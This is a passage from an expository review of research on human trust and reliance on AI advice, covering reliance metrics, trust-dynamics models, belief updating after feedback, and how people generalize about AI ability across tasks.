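Behavior is easier to compare with an AI's performance. Ranes and colleagues recorded how often pilots switched automation on unprompted, how often they did so when a message suggested it, and how long they left it on. In studies of advice, researchers often count how many of a person's final answers agree with the AI's, or how often the person switches to the AI's answer after disagreeing. Checking can serve as a measure even between AI agents, since an agent that uses resources to check another's work is not fully relying on it.

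Most experiments now ask for an answer before and after the advice, so that researchers can see what the advice changed. If the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the person's first answer, R is the recommendation and B is the final answer. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it completely and 0.5 if they average their first answer with the AI's recommendation.

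Giving advice a high weight is a mistake when the advice is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed two ratios for answers that are either right or wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

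In this invented example, a dispatcher estimates how many minutes six deliveries will take. An estimate counts as correct if it is within five minutes of the true time.

| Trial | True time | First answer (A) | AI's advice (R) | Final answer (B) | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | Accepted correct advice |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 75 | 0.25 | Mostly ignored correct advice |
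| 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | Accepted correct advice |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 0.00 | Rejected wrong advice |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 65 | 0.75 | Mostly followed wrong advice |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Undefined | Agreed from the start |

In trial 2, the weight of advice is (75 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.25. The average over the five trials with a defined weight is 0.6. In trials 1 to 3, the dispatcher was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dispatcher ended with a correct answer in two of them, so relative AI reliance is 2/3, or 67%. In trials 4 and 5, the dispatcher was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dispatcher stayed right in one of them, so relative self-reliance is 1/2, or 50%.

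Trial 6 counts toward neither ratio. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the AI all along relied on it. But ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* judged reliance only by whether the final answer was right. On that approach, a person who makes the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice counts as relying on it too much.

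A second dispatcher fully adopts the advice in trials 1 to 3 and ignores it in trials 4 and 5. The average weight of advice is again 0.6, but both ratios are 100%. A third dispatcher, who copies the AI every time, has an average weight of 1, a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. So the average weight can't distinguish the first dispatcher from the second, who made no mistakes, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the first from the third, because both got four of the six answers right.

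Looking at only one of the two ratios can be misleading. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews they saw. Without explanations, people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance), and people who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). People therefore switched from a right answer to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. This makes the 71.9% figure weak evidence that people could recognize wrong advice, although the researchers interpreted it that way.

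When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. The gap between these rates was about 8 points, up from less than 2 without the highlights. This suggests somewhat better resolution, though the increase in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, found that explanations with examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than explanations without them, so people seem to have become more willing to follow the AI in general.

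### Reward lost through misplaced reliance

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, combine both kinds of mistake in one number, the trust calibration distance:

T = G − g

G is the total reward the team would have earned by following the best opinion in every case, and g is the reward it actually earned. If each correct estimate in the example is worth one point, G is 6, because at least one party was right in every trial. The first dispatcher earned 4 points, so the distance between G and g is 2. It is 0 for the second dispatcher and 2 for the third. The distance measures how much reward the team lost through misplaced reliance, but it doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI too much or too little.

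The distance also counts losses that nobody could have avoided. If an AI is right 90% of the time and gives no sign of which answers are wrong, a person who is right 80% of the time should always follow it, but will still have a distance of about 10 after 100 tasks. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that people probably can't reach 100% on both of their ratios in practice, because random errors have no pattern that would let people spot them. The distance also grows when everyone on the team is wrong, although no choice between their opinions would have helped.

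The researchers use this measure to evaluate a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the features of each case and learns from the resulting rewards. Their algorithm takes the case and everyone's opinions as input, estimates the best answer, and labels the opinions that match it as trustworthy. On data from three earlier sets of experiments, following the algorithm would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants earned. Because this result was calculated from existing data, it doesn't show whether people would follow the algorithm's advice about whom to trust.

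### When stated trust and behavior disagree

Henrique and Santos treat reliance as a stand-in for trust, which works only if people rely more on what they trust more. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026), in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, tested this with 27 students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code. The students had two 20-minute blocks to solve up to eight problems. Before and after each block, they answered questions about Copilot on a scale from 0 to 10, such as how confident they were that it would help them avoid bugs.

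Students' trust in Copilot before a block did not predict how many of its suggestions they accepted. Each extra point of trust was associated with an estimated 1% fewer acceptances, with a 95% interval from about 10% fewer to 8% more, so a modest link remains possible. Students who accepted more suggestions solved more problems, and those who solved more problems trusted Copilot more afterward.

Gardella and colleagues suggest that trust mattered little because accepting a suggestion carried almost no risk. Students could run ready-made tests on the code and undo anything that failed. This fits Lee and See's definition, under which trust matters only when someone has something to lose. The same students might have been more selective if a bad suggestion could have damaged a working program. The measure also missed code that students copied by hand.

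Ranes and colleagues found a similar gap in 17 US Army aviators, who managed four simulated flight tasks at once with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Scores on the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues did not predict how much the aviators used the automation. The automation's reliability did not predict use either, so the aviators' behavior wasn't a good guide to calibration either. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high.

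People can also rely heavily on something they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but often used it instead of asking a human expert, partly because asking a person had social drawbacks.

People's ratings of an adviser sometimes reflect its quality more accurately than their reliance on it does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, as if they had noticed no difference in quality, but their ratings still reflected some of that difference.

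Stated trust is probably some guide to reliance, but too weak a guide to replace observing it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in what people said accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. The null results from the programmers and aviators come from small samples, which could easily miss a link of moderate strength.

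### Feeling calibrated and being calibrated

Asking people whether their trust is calibrated measures only how calibrated they feel. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea, each about an AI system they used. The survey measured "trust calibration" by asking whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated. But Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, so someone who completely trusted a poor system could sincerely give themselves the highest score. Rehman stresses that felt calibration may differ from actual calibration.

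A change in average trust doesn't show whether calibration has improved, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time. Half of its users expect it to be right 95% of the time and the other half expect 55%. The average expectation is 75%, but every user is off by 20 points. If training brings everyone to 75%, calibration becomes perfect without any change in the average. If a warning instead lowers everyone's expectation by 10 points, the average falls to 65%, but the average error is still 20 points, because the users who trusted the AI too much are now off by 10 points and the others by 30.

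People's average scores for appropriate reliance can rise even if they get no better at recognizing an AI's mistakes. When the AI is right more often than it is wrong, they can raise their scores just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, so there was no evidence that people had become better at recognizing its mistakes.

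## How a person's trust changes after each success and failure

Researchers use the term "trust dynamics" for the way a person's trust changes from one interaction to the next. They often study it by asking people about their trust after every task. Suppose two pilots both rate their trust in an autopilot at 60 out of 100 after a month. One started at 30 and has trusted it a little more each week, while the other started at 90 and has just seen it fail. They will probably react differently to its next mistake.

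### The pasteurizer experiment

Much of this research goes back to a 1992 experiment by Neville Moray and John Lee, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after the faults.

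Lee and Moray then built a time-series model, an equation that predicts trust on one trial from trust on the previous trial and from what has just happened. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, who adapted the model to pilots for the US Air Force, give its coefficients:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

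Performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do, and fault size is a code from 0 (no fault) to 4. Suppose performance stays at 70%. Without faults, trust settles at about 8.0. If a fault of size 4 occurs on one trial and performance doesn't change, trust falls to 5.0, then recovers to 7.5 on the next trial and 7.7 on the one after. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling by smaller and smaller steps toward about 3.8. A fault that also lowers performance by ten percentage points immediately reduces trust by another 0.6 points.

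The equation includes only one previous trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older events still have some influence through the previous level of trust, 57% of which carries over each time. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), likewise reports that a fault affected trust over several trials.

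These ratings helped predict what people did. In further experiments with the plant, Lee found that a model combining trust, confidence in one's own manual control and each person's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. This link is much closer than the ones among programmers and aviators in the previous section, though trust accounts for only part of it. People also checked a controller more often when they did not trust it.

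There are two reasons to be careful with this work. First, participants were instructed to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, as well as by their faith and trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) suggests that this wording may have led them to tie their trust to performance, the link that then appeared in the model. Second, when researchers tried in 2021 to repeat a later experiment of this type, Muir and Moray's (1996) study with a simulated pasteurizer, their data did not show the original patterns. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists this attempt.

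### Failures, outcomes and contrasts

The pumps in Lee and Moray's study almost never failed, and neither did the automation in a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, in which people saw about 20 successes and one or two failures. Trust dropped sharply in both studies, but perhaps only because failures were so rare. Yang and colleagues therefore tested decision aids that failed often.

The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, spent four minutes on an unrelated memory task, and then took 40 recognition tests. In each test, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An "image recognition algorithm" then recommended one of the two, and they could change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they marked their trust in the algorithm on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the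 time, depending on the participant. Participants knew it was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

The table gives the average change in trust for each combination of the participant's first answer, the aid's advice and the participant's final answer. It leaves out two very rare combinations in which participants switched away from an answer the aid had just supported.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
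|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures moved trust about three times as far as successes, even though the least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40 trials. This pattern, which researchers call a negativity bias, isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the counting rule from the section on human teams, a failure moves an estimate of 67% twice as far as a success, and an estimate of 80% four times as far, because someone who expects success learns little from seeing it. Participants' average trust ended between 57 and 82. If we treat their ratings as estimates of accuracy, the observed ratio of about three is close to what the counting rule would produce.

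The effect of the final outcome is harder to justify. Two rows of the table describe participants who were right at first and then received wrong advice. Their trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they followed the advice and got the answer wrong. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, but participants lost less trust when it did no harm. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Part of the difference might instead arise because people who followed the advice may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose. Successes showed no clear outcome bias. When participants were wrong at first and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and 1.6 if they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

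The change in trust also depended on whether participants' own first answer had been right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if their first answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 if it had been right. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more if their first answer had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and consider it irrational. But people can reasonably treat a question they got wrong as probably harder than one they got right. Success on a hard question is better evidence of skill than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question is more worrying. That reasoning might not help in a task like this, where the researchers had set the aid's accuracy in advance, but participants had no way of knowing that.

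In this experiment, the algorithm gained the most trust when it was right and the participant was wrong. By contrast, Boorman and colleagues, whose participants bet on advisers, found that human advisers got hardly any credit for correct predictions that the participant disagreed with. Perhaps people find it easier to be corrected by a machine, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

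After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The aid's reliability had no measurable effect on how much a single success or failure changed trust. Participants trusted the less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often. Their general tendency to trust machines, which they had reported beforehand, did not affect the individual changes either, but it did predict their final level of trust.

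### The Beta model

In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount on the fifth trial as on the five-hundredth, and a long run of faults could push predicted trust below the scale's minimum. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that avoids both problems. They designed it to reproduce three earlier findings: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as people gain experience with a system.

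In their model, trust follows a Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which work like running totals of good and bad experience:

- after a success, a increases by ws
- after a failure, b increases by wf
- predicted trust = a / (a + b)

Each person has four numbers: the starting values of a and b, and the weights ws and wf they give to a success and a failure. The counting rule is the special case where all four equal 1.

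For example, a person who starts with a = b = 100 has a trust of 0.50. If their weights are ws = 20 and wf = 50, one success raises trust by about 0.045, to 120/220, or 0.545. One failure would instead lower it by 0.10, to 100/250, or 0.40.

If the same person sees 80 successes and 20 failures, a is 100 + 80 × 20 = 1,700 and b is 100 + 20 × 50 = 1,100, so trust is 0.607. Another failure lowers it by only 1.1 points, and another success raises it by 0.3. The weights haven't changed, but each new event is now small relative to the total.

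In this model, a failure moves trust further than a success only when trust is above a threshold, which is about 0.31 at the start of the example. Below that, a success changes the person's trust more, even though they give failures two and a half times the weight. If the two weights were equal, the threshold would be 0.50.

After many trials with a system whose reliability r stays constant, the starting values no longer matter and trust approaches a fixed level:

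long-run trust = r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

At 80% reliability with the weights above, this is 16 / (16 + 10), or about 0.62. More experience will not close the gap between 0.62 and 0.80, because each new batch of evidence contains the same imbalance. The size of the gap depends on how reliable the system is:

| Reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, failures weighted 2.5 times |
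|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

This person's trust is too low at every level of reliability, but it has good resolution between systems, rising by 30 points from the first row to the third while reliability rises by 20. This person could choose well between two AI systems and still rely too little on the better one.

The weights of 20 and 50 are an illustration from Guo and Yang's paper, not an estimate for a typical person. Applying the long-run formula to the final ratings in the picture experiment (57, 74 and 82) gives failures about 1.4 to 2 times the weight of successes. This estimate is rough because trust may not have settled after 40 trials.

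A trust rating also isn't a probability, so someone who rates their trust at 62 may still correctly expect the system to get 80 of the next 100 tasks right. So while the formula shows that unequal weights can cause lasting undertrust, fitting it to trust ratings can't establish that this happens in people.

### How well the model fits, and whom

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Each person had flown four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, helped by a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers learned typical values of the four numbers from the other 38 people, then adjusted them to fit that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

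The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a model called Optimo. Guo and Yang had altered the other two so that all three models used the detector's record of successes and failures and no other information about behavior. For most people, the estimated weight of a failure was larger than that of a success. This is better evidence for a negativity bias than a comparison of average changes in trust, because the model already accounts for failures being more informative to someone with high trust.

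The model needed regular trust ratings from the person to predict well. Its error was 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not compare it with the simplest alternative, assuming that trust stays at the person's last rating. If trust settles down as they found, that rule might predict it quite well. The model also assumes that the system's ability never changes, that each result is a clear success or failure, and that the person learns the result immediately. None of these assumptions holds for an AI teammate that drafts reports.

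The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang grouped participants by the size of the model's prediction error and how low their trust was, and found three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers," whose trust followed the detector's performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely throughout. "Disbelievers'" trust stayed near the bottom of the scale whatever the detector did, and this group included the four participants who almost always reported very low trust.

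"Bayesian" here means only that the model predicts a person's ratings well. The label may sound like praise, since Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, but someone in this group can give failures two and a half times the weight of successes and end up 18 points too low. "Oscillator" is partly a name for people the model predicts badly, and they may have had reasons for changing their minds that the model doesn't include.

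Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people whose threat detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They also measured 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed between the types. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted and in a more positive mood. The seven characteristics predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy. How much better that is than always guessing the most common type depends on what share of people belong to it.

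Disbelief was sometimes justified in this experiment. At 62% reliability, the detector raised 44 alarms in 100 trials, of which only 8 were correct, while 54 of its 56 all-clear signals were correct. It made sense to check nearly every alarm and almost none of the all-clears, but the researchers asked for a single rating of trust in the detector rather than separate ratings for alarms and all-clears. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow its recommendations blindly, which was reasonable for alarms but wasted time when the detector gave an all-clear.

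Yang co-wrote both of these studies and the picture experiment, so it would help if other laboratories found the same types. Chung and Yang cite two research groups that did similar analyses with other tasks and measures, and each found two types instead of three. One divided people into followers and preservers, and the other into the confident and the skeptical. People clearly differ in how their trust changes, but the number of types seems to depend partly on how researchers look for them.

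### Beliefs that stay the same after feedback

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people about an AI's accuracy after every trial, and most answers did not change at all. This differs from the Beta model, in which every success and failure changes trust at least slightly.

Participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on trip planning and 90% on questions about pictures. On each trial, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate.

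To work out how far each person's belief should have moved, the researchers asked them before each task how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were correct, and how accurate if it were incorrect. Suppose someone starts at 60% and would go up to 65% after a success and down to 52.5% after a failure. Under Bayes' rule, these answers imply that the person gives their initial opinion as much weight as seven earlier observations. The rule then gives the belief they should hold after any series of results. The benchmark therefore allows for people who start with firm opinions, and measures only whether they follow the evidence as much as their answers implied they would.

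People's beliefs about the AI moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayesian updating would have moved them (the slope of actual changes against Bayesian changes was 0.494). This could mean that everyone learns from an AI's successes and failures, but too slowly.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same 7,200 trials, shows that this average combines two different kinds of response. In 67.3% of trials, people did not change their stated belief after feedback. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (slope 0.949, 95% interval 0.831 to 1.081).

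The higher slope comes only from trials that the researchers selected because the answer had moved, and selecting trials this way can make slow learners look like fast ones. The slope therefore doesn't establish that people are nearly perfect learners who are sometimes inattentive. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for a rise of 4 points on every trial, but a person's private opinion rises by only 2. The person doesn't bother to move the slider for a 2-point change, so they wait until the difference reaches 4 points and then report all of it. Their answer rises by 4 points on every second trial and stays the same on the others. The trials with movement match Bayes' rule exactly, although the person is learning at half the Bayesian rate.

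A second person might ignore every other result, learn perfectly from the rest, and give the same answers, so we couldn't tell the two people apart from the data. An answer could also stay where it was because the person rounded to the nearest ten, got tired of the question or saw no reason to report small changes. The reanalysis makes this point too, and treats 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as a rate of learning.

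Feedback was more likely to change a person's answer when it was surprising, for example when the AI failed after the person had put its chances of success at 90%. This could happen because people ignore small surprises, or because they notice them but don't report them. Failures were also somewhat more likely than successes to change an answer, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the surprise, which again points toward a negativity bias. But the same pattern could arise because people who already rate the AI highly have little room to raise their rating.

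Participants who never changed an answer in all 30 trials started about as far from the AI's actual accuracy as everyone else, with an average error of 29.5 points, and saw equally surprising feedback. Their error was still 29.5 points at the end of a task. The other participants' error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points, still a large error after ten trials with complete feedback. Someone who started without an opinion and applied the counting rule would have been off by an average of about 4 points.

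The researchers also compared 13 simple models of how beliefs might change over the ten trials of a task. A model in which the belief never changed best fit 35.5% of the 656 series, and a rule with different learning rates for good and bad news best fit another 26.1%. The plain Bayesian rule best fit only 6 series. These exact shares are not very reliable, because ten trials are too few to identify a rule with confidence. When the researchers simulated people who followed the good-and-bad-news rule, their method correctly identified it only 40% of the time.

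Average changes in trust from other experiments may hide the same mixture. In the picture experiment, a success raised trust by between 1 and 2 points on average. Most people could have moved their mark slightly, or most could have left it alone while a few moved it a long way. Judging whether a user has noticed an AI system's improvement would require knowing which of these happened.

### Five weeks with the same agent

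These experiments took a few hours at most, except for Lee and Moray's, which took three days. Participants usually learned right away whether the machine had been correct. In a real team, people work with an AI for weeks and often don't find out whether it was correct. The classroom study *Out of sync* comes closer to these conditions. 48 students in 17 teams worked on problems with an AI agent in five weekly sessions, each with about ten minutes of team chat. A technical problem spoiled one session, so the main results come from the other four.

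The agent decided when to speak. In nine teams, it challenged the group when everyone agreed too quickly, and in the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and pointed out overlooked contributions. Students rated its helpfulness after each session. Trust might grow from such judgments, although they are not quite ratings of trust.

The students' ratings followed the agent's recent behavior. The trust in AI they reported before the study predicted neither how helpful they found the agent nor how their ratings changed. Once the researchers accounted for what the agent was doing at the time, they found no evidence that earlier impressions carried over. In the picture experiment, by contrast, people's general tendency to trust machines still made a difference after 40 trials. The results may differ because students pay more attention to an agent they talk to than to a line of text that recommends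 a picture, but a study with 17 teams could also easily miss a modest effect of prior trust.

Within a team, students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it said more, and this link was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The study did not test whether they found it more helpful when it was right, which would have been difficult because the agent had instructions not to supply final answers or propose solutions. The researchers describe the students as continuously calibrating their judgments, but the ratings responded to how much the agent said and were not calibrated in the sense of matching its competence.

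Even the link between students' ratings of the agent and how much it said is uncertain. After the first session, the researchers changed the agent's instructions, partly because it seemed to contribute too little. The new version had somewhat looser rules and a different system for deciding when to speak. If it also talked more, students may have rated it higher partly because of what it said and when it spoke.

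Teams could work well together even when they rated their agent poorly. Students rated the encouraging agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that worked with it reported worse collaboration than the other teams in the first session and better collaboration in the last. The agent may have slowly taught them to include one another. Or they may have bonded over a teammate they found useless, since the teams that rated the agent least helpful tended to improve the most.

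## How people generalize from one task to another, and what happens when the AI changes

In most of the experiments described so far, the machine did one kind of task repeatedly, so people could judge it by its record on that task. But teams often give an AI teammate built on a language model kinds of work it has not done for them before. Someone who has seen it write good summaries may have to guess whether it can also check a budget.

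People make such guesses about each other too, often with good reason. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, and a qualified accountant can probably check a budget. Such inferences are less safe with an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Chen and colleagues add that AI systems lack the reputation, role and accountability that help people make sense of a colleague's unexpected failure.

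### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people use an AI's answer to one question to form a belief about how it will do on another. To measure it, they asked survey respondents to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in law, mathematics, logic and other subjects.

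For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find pairs that did change beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the earlier responses. When given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalize in fairly regular ways, based on what the questions are about.

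BERT also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%). In one example, people who saw a model get a basic question about color wrong would expect less of it on a difficult chemistry question, but a right answer would hardly change their expectations.

People who saw Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. That inference would be sensible if the model were a person, but it can go wrong with an AI. In this case, Llama-2 went on to get an arithmetic problem wrong. It also tracked which soccer player was in which position in one problem and failed on another with almost the same wording.

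Because people choose what to use an AI for, a more capable AI can have a worse record in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user knows the first model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user then assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%. It gives 100 more correct answers than the first model, but also 100 wrong ones that the user believes.

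Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to predict what people would believe about a model after seeing one of its answers. They scored each model by how well those beliefs matched its performance. GPT-4, the most capable, had the best score (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst (0.379) when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. The second weighting suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the AI. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

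The evidence for that reversal is thin. The best score in the second comparison was only 0.392, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. That comparison puts almost all the weight on questions the model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people would give any of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The survey also asked about an unnamed model, so it did not measure anything people had learned from using GPT-4. The results show more clearly that people can't learn much from one answer about where any of these models will fail.

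### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux propose, more specifically, that people expect the same tasks to be difficult for an AI as for humans. They call this human projection.

How hard a problem is for people helps in judging a person's ability. Suppose strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should lower the probability that the student is strong from 50% to 9% after a failure on an easy problem, but only to 27% after a failure on a hard one. Solving a hard problem should raise it to 78%, and solving an easy one only to 55%. But if an AI's mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, its failure on an easy problem is no worse a sign than its failure on a hard one.

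In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for people recruited online, and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a random person's. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They seem to have suspected that ChatGPT was different, but not that how hard people found a problem was irrelevant to its performance. When participants learned how ChatGPT had done on another problem, they lowered their predictions most after a failure on an easy problem and raised them most after a success on a hard one.

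A second experiment gave 117 participants practice at choosing between a human and an AI. They made 60 decisions about which should solve a problem, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would solve 72% on average, compared with 66% if the AI did everything.

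When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as evidence that a humanlike appearance encourages projection, in which people see the AI do better on hard problems, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to do better on easy ones too.

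Some of these participants may have had bad luck. They saw only the results of the option they chose, so someone who divided the 30 easy problems equally between the AI and the humans saw 15 results from each. With so few results, the AI would do at least as well as the humans roughly 30% of the time by chance. Chance doesn't explain the difference between the two presentations as easily, since the success rates were the same in both. But each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the general idea, reporting that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they have seen evidence against it.

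Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection on 905 current or expecting parents, using real conversations with a parenting chatbot. All the answers they showed were useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is closer to the question than advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) and 15 people (3.3%), respectively, used the chatbot afterward.

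The researchers consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because parents rated most of this chatbot's answers as highly useful. But a parent who sees a few answers doesn't know that. To decide whether the reaction is a mistake in general, we would need to know whether chatbots that make strange errors are also less accurate overall.

### Where current models fail

The 2023 results are a poor guide to what today's models can do, but the tasks that are hard for current models still differ from those that are hard for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had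 solved the original. Each model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer each of the four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. For the same five models, this averaged 86%.

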